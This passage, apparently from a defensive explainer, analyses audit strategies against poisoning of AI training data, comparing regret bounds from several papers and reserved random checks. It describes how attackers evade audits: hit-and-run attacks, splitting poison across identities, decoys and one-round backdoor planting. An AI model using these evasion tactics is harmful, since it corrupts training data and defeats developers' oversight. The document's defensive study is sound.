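If the opponent reacts only to the last m rounds, the remedy is to repeat each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. In the vendor example, an attack can occur only in the first month of a six-month batch of audits on A, so the average loss is at most 0.17. A batch on B averages at least 0.73, so the averages now reflect the benefit of deterrence.

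For EXP3 with batches, policy regret is at most about

$$(m+1)\,(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

The average per round still shrinks, but more slowly than before. With ten options, 2,000 rounds and m = 1, the bound is 0.86 per round, where the largest possible loss is 1. Batches also make the audits easier to predict, although the proof allows for an opponent who remembers m rounds and uses that memory to exploit this.

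### Two guarantees for defenders who learn

In *Regret Minimizing Audits*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2011) designed a learning rule for hospital audits like those in *Audit Games*. The hospital chooses how many records of each type to inspect, such as celebrities' records and ordinary patients' records. They assumed the worst case, in which one adversary controls all the employees and knows the audit mechanism.

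The rule gives a weight to every possible inspection plan and picks a plan at random according to the weights. It then uses the violations found to estimate how much each plan would have lost, and adjusts the weights. With N plans and T rounds, the average regret stays below the following bound, except with probability ε:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N/\varepsilon)}{T}}+\frac{2\ln N}{T}$$

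In their example, a hospital has nine plans and audits daily for five years (1,825 rounds). With 99% probability, its average regret is at most about 0.29 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take more than 40 years of daily audits. With monthly audits, the bound is still above 1 after five years, so it guarantees nothing.

The proof requires loss estimates that are right on average and whose errors are independent between rounds. The hospital example also assumes that inspections never miss a violation. A developer would struggle to produce such estimates, since it may not know how much poison its checks missed. Blocki and colleagues also measure ordinary regret, which compares the real plan with a hypothetical best plan facing the same violations. This measure doesn't account for violations that a different plan would have deterred.

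The paper acknowledges that its rule offers little protection against someone who behaves well for many rounds, attacks once and leaves. It suggests adding measures that stop the attacker from leaving, and inspecting every action of any type that could be catastrophic. A developer could do the first by withholding part of a vendor's payment until later audits are complete.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a Stackelberg game repeated over many rounds. The attackers can differ from round to round, but each belongs to one of k types that the defender knows in advance. For each type, the defender's possible policies divide into regions within which that attacker chooses the same target. The defender's payoff changes linearly within a region, so the defender only needs to consider policies at or very near the corners. There are finitely many of these, so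 the defender can use a standard learning rule to choose among them.

With n targets, and ignoring constant factors, the total regret grows as follows:

| What the defender learns after each round | Regret |
|---|---|
| The attacker's type | $\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log(nk)}$ |
| Only which target the attacker chose | $T^{2/3}\,nk\,\log^{1/3}(nk)$ |

This comparison is fairer than ordinary regret because each attacker responds to the alternative policy. It still doesn't account for an attacker whose behaviour depends on audits in earlier rounds. The second bound also assumes that the sequence of attackers is fixed before the first round, and Balcan and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds without that assumption.

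The defender needs the list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which each new attacker chooses a harmless target only if the audit probability lies in one particular half of the range that made the previous attacker do so. The defender has to guess which half and is wrong half the time. A single probability inside the last and smallest range would have made every attacker choose a harmless target, so the regret is at least T/2.

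For training data, the feedback is an even bigger obstacle than the list. A developer seldom learns which contributor an attacker used, and may not learn that an attack took place. Having many targets is also a problem. With 1,000 contributors and two attacker types, the first bound gives no useful guarantee until about 15 million rounds, again ignoring constants. Learning is more realistic when there are few options, such as the roughly m² candidate policies that Das and colleagues have EXP3 choose from when the mix of m contributor types is unknown.

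### How far the evidence goes

The results on CUSUM, regret and policy regret are mathematical proofs that hold only under their assumptions. The rules for watching many sources also have support from simulations, and the evidence for FoolsGold comes from experiments in which the researchers controlled the attackers. None of these studies tested a method on real contributors of training data trying to evade audits. According to Balcan and colleagues, the US Coast Guard and other security agencies use algorithms to calculate random patrols, but those algorithms treat the attacker's preferences as known instead of learning them.

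### Reserving a share for random audits

Even without a learning guarantee, a developer can get some protection against all three responses by setting aside a fixed share of the budget for random checks. Suppose it spends the rest on the watchlist from the running example, which normally contains 60% of malicious contributors. The table shows the chance of at least one find if checks never err. In the last two columns, the attacker has learned to keep all five malicious contributors off the list. The last column covers twelve rounds, each with new deliveries and a new budget of 2,000 checks.

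| Share reserved | List works, one round | All five avoid it, one round | All five avoid it, 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 97% | 5% | 45% |
| 20% | 96% | 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 92% | 22% | 95% |

Reserving 20% of the checks loses about one percentage point when the list works. When the list fails, the reserved checks raise the developer's chance of finding something within twelve rounds from zero to 70%. The loss is small because the last few hundred checks on the watchlist mostly go to contributors the auditor has already examined thoroughly.

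The reserved checks work just as well if the attacker splits its poison across 25 identities or waits until it has a clean record. Decoys can't divert the checks either, provided the developer makes the draw after the deliveries arrive and never adjusts it based on earlier results.

The 20% reserve mainly protects against long campaigns. An attacker who needs only one round to plant a backdoor still escapes it nine times out of ten. If checks wrongly flag 1% of honest documents, the reserve also produces about four false flags per round for the auditor to resolve.
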